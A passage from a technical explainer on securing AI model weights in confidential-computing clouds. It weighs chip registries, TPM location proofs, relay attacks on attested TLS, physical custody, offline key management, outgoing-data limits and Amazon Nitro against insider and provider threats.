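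*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a format for these statements. The format has no built-in way to revoke a statement, so the expiry date is the main limit on outdated information. The profile recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool sets five years by default.

*Proof of Cloud*, by researchers from Flashbots and the Technical University of Munich, proposes a more elaborate check. A server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps hashes of the software loaded at start-up, and TDX keeps overlapping records for the protected machine. The verifier compares the two sets to confirm that they come from the same server, and uses the provider's certificate for the TPM to identify whose server it is. On an ordinary cloud machine, the provider runs the TPM as software, so the result depends on the provider's honesty.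 On a bare-metal server, a physical TPM and Intel's measured start-up also let the verifier detect an altered hypervisor.

The team built a prototype on Google's bare-metal TDX servers. The method doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which measures a virtual machine only at launch. It is also slower than checking a chip list. *TEE Anchor* cites about 300 milliseconds for a statement from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM.

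The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared database of verified machines. According to *TEE Anchor*, several independent organisations manage it and add machines by majority vote, using evidence such as a member's physical visit or tamper-evident radio tags. Outside verification makes the registry less dependent on one provider's claims, but visits are hard to scale. In December 2025, zkVerify (2025) was still announcing additions one at a time, with "a sixth machine" due in the following weeks.

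These schemes show where a machine was when somebody last checked. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a colluding data centre operator could carry an endorsed server out of the building, and it would still pass until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. With Intel's default setting, that could take up to five years.

### When a genuine report comes from another machine

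A chip list is useful only if the machine that receives the secret is the one that produced the report. Research on attested TLS shows how this condition can fail. TLS connections begin with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. A server can produce its attestation evidence before, during or after the handshake.

Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, used ProVerif, a program that searches communication protocols for attacks, to examine evidence produced during the handshake. In the seven methods that failed to prevent relaying, the report contained random numbers chosen by the client, a value derived from the start of the handshake, the server's public key, or combinations of these.

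In the simplest relay, a client connects to an attacker's server and sends a random number. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine protected machine and passes back the genuine report that contains it. The client accepts the report and sends its secret to the attacker. Putting the server's public key in the report prevents this attack, but the defence fails if anyone outside the protected machine has the matching private key, perhaps because an operator supplied the key at start-up or a bug leaked it.

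According to *TLS and TEEs*, by Cocos AI, one of the affected vendors, the finding was presented to an internet standards group in January 2026. SC Media reported the finding that July. Sardar notes that Meta's system was vulnerable even after an extensive review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which had not used formal methods.

Sardar and colleagues propose producing the evidence after the handshake, once the client has authenticated the server. Sardar's slides list no known attacks on this approach, but *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* says its formal analysis was still under way. A later proposal, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), ties the evidence to the key the server uses for the current connection and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. Its developers tested it on hardware from the Chinese chip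 maker Hygon.

*TEE Anchor* proposes another safeguard, which is to confirm that the machine is in a guarded building. It argues that relaying against a well-designed protocol requires a leaked private key, and that such a leak requires a physical attack. But this leaves out software bugs, which Sardar names as one cause of leaks. A location check therefore doesn't replace a sound connection protocol.

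In the reference design for model weights, an attacker who relays the exchange should receive only a message that they cannot decrypt without the protected machine's private key. The machine should therefore generate that key itself and never export it.

### Racks, people and the life of a chip

Locks, cameras and alarms on a rack make it harder for a technician to attach a device to a server. They have to record every opening of the rack, because a technician can install the newest memory-bus devices within minutes and could remove them before a weekly inspection. Tamper-evident seals reveal tampering but don't prevent it, so they depend on an inspector who doesn't report to the person who broke them.

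Requiring two people for any work on a server stops a technician who acts alone, but not the provider if both people work for it and follow the same orders. A model owner could address this by employing one of the two people or appointing an outside guard, and by ensuring that neither can open the rack alone. This is easier for a separate cage of rented servers than for machines that many customers share.

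Physical custody has to start before installation, because a key extracted at a warehouse or by a previous owner still works after the chip enters a guarded rack. *TEE Anchor* leaves this risk to the organisation that manages the machines. That organisation can buy from a trusted channel and, on Intel's platforms, reset some of the information a forger could use. The root secret in an AMD processor's fuses cannot be reset in this way, so the buyer has to know where the chip has been.

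Custody also matters when a chip leaves service. The provider should remove the chip's entry from the list before the chip leaves the building, or the next owner could use an extracted key to pass the check. Removing the entry doesn't protect files that the server encrypted with a key derived from the chip's VCEK. The owner of those files needs to delete or re-encrypt them. If an insider has already copied them, destroying the chip gives some further protection.

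Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a model in which one company controls the manufacture, preparation and operation of the hardware. They note that outsiders can't independently verify that process, so customers still have to trust Apple.

### Limiting what a stolen key or server can yield

If an offline KMS connects for one hour in a 30-day month, a forger can reach it only about 0.14 per cent of the time. The owner also knows how many requests to expect. If eight servers are due to start and nine valid requests arrive, staff can refuse them all and investigate, provided the system waits for their approval before releasing any keys.

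An offline KMS suits a few servers that run for weeks. A large service starts and replaces servers all the time, so its KMS would have to be online almost constantly, and a forged request would be harder to notice. The owner's staff also still decide when to connect the KMS and which requests to approve.

Limits on outgoing data address the separate risk that somebody who controls a running server copies the unencrypted weights. Copying a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection could take under half an hour, but a connection limited to one megabyte per second would need about 23 days. The limited connection could still carry roughly a million characters of plain English text per second, enough for a server to answer many users. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early versions of such limits.

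These limits can hinder the owner's staff as well as an intruder, as long as the person copying the weights can't change the limits. They offer little protection against a forged report if the thief already has the encrypted file, because then only the short decryption key has to leave. If the provider's network equipment enforces the limits, the provider's network staff can lift them.

### Servers without an administrator's login

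The design of Amazon's Nitro servers limits remote administrators' access. Amazon says that its operators cannot log in to the host and can manage it only through a restricted set of commands, none of which gives access to a customer's memory. Separate hardware handles networking and storage. This protection doesn't depend on an endorsement key, and customers already use it.

NCC Group's 2023 review found no gaps in the design that would undermine Amazon's claims about operator access. But an architecture review can't show what firmware a particular server runs today, or prevent the engineers who write and approve that firmware from adding a backdoor. The owner therefore no longer has to trust each administrator but still has to trust Amazon's engineering and release process, and technicians can still reach the hardware.

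| Safeguard | Insiders it mainly hinders | Whom the owner still has to trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip list | Chip-owning administrator | Whoever guards and records the chips | Possible now with ordinary certificates; *TEE Anchor* is a prototype |
| Google's host registry | Chip-owning administrator | Google | Available for TDX |
| Intel's ownership statements | Chip-owning administrator | The signer, often the provider | Draft format and early tools |
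| TPM-based location proof | Chip-owning administrator; on bare metal, also one who alters the hypervisor | The provider's physical security and certificates | Prototype |
| Monitored racks and two-person access | Technician | The guards and their employer | Possible with existing equipment |
| Offline KMS | Chip-owning administrator | The owner's KMS staff | Recommended by Pattern Labs and Anthropic |
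| Limits on outgoing data | Remote administrator, owner's staff | Whoever controls the limit | Early versions in use at Anthropic |
| Nitro | Remote administrator | Amazon's engineers and physical security | In use |

### When the provider itself is the suspect

Chip lists and location checks require the owner to trust the provider again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. A provider that wants the weights can attack a listed processor in its own building. It can also move the processor to a laboratory without updating the registry, or add a processor to the registry after extracting its key. The owner's check passes in each case, because the provider controls both the hardware and the record of where it is.

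*Proof of Cloud* makes this trust explicit. It treats the data centre as a disinterested third party and assumes that the provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue from a physical attack than it could gain. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a similar reliance on trust in Microsoft's Azure Attestation, where customers trust Microsoft's signature and can't independently verify the hardware.

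The economic assumption is reasonable for most customers, whose data is worth far less than a large cloud company's reputation. It is weaker for the weights of a leading model, which may be valuable to a provider that develops competing models. The risk to its reputation also deters a provider only if it expects to be found out, and a government that compels the provider to act in secret may not care about the provider's reputation.

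Location checks are more useful when one company guards the hardware and another runs the software. If the company that guards the building signs the chip list, an administrator at the cloud company can't add a processor kept at home. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that in conventional clouds, one company usually does both jobs, or the two companies are linked by contract. An owner who suspects the provider would need an independent party to keep the list and control physical access to the servers.

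Without such a party, the owner can still limit the suspected provider to storing encrypted backups.
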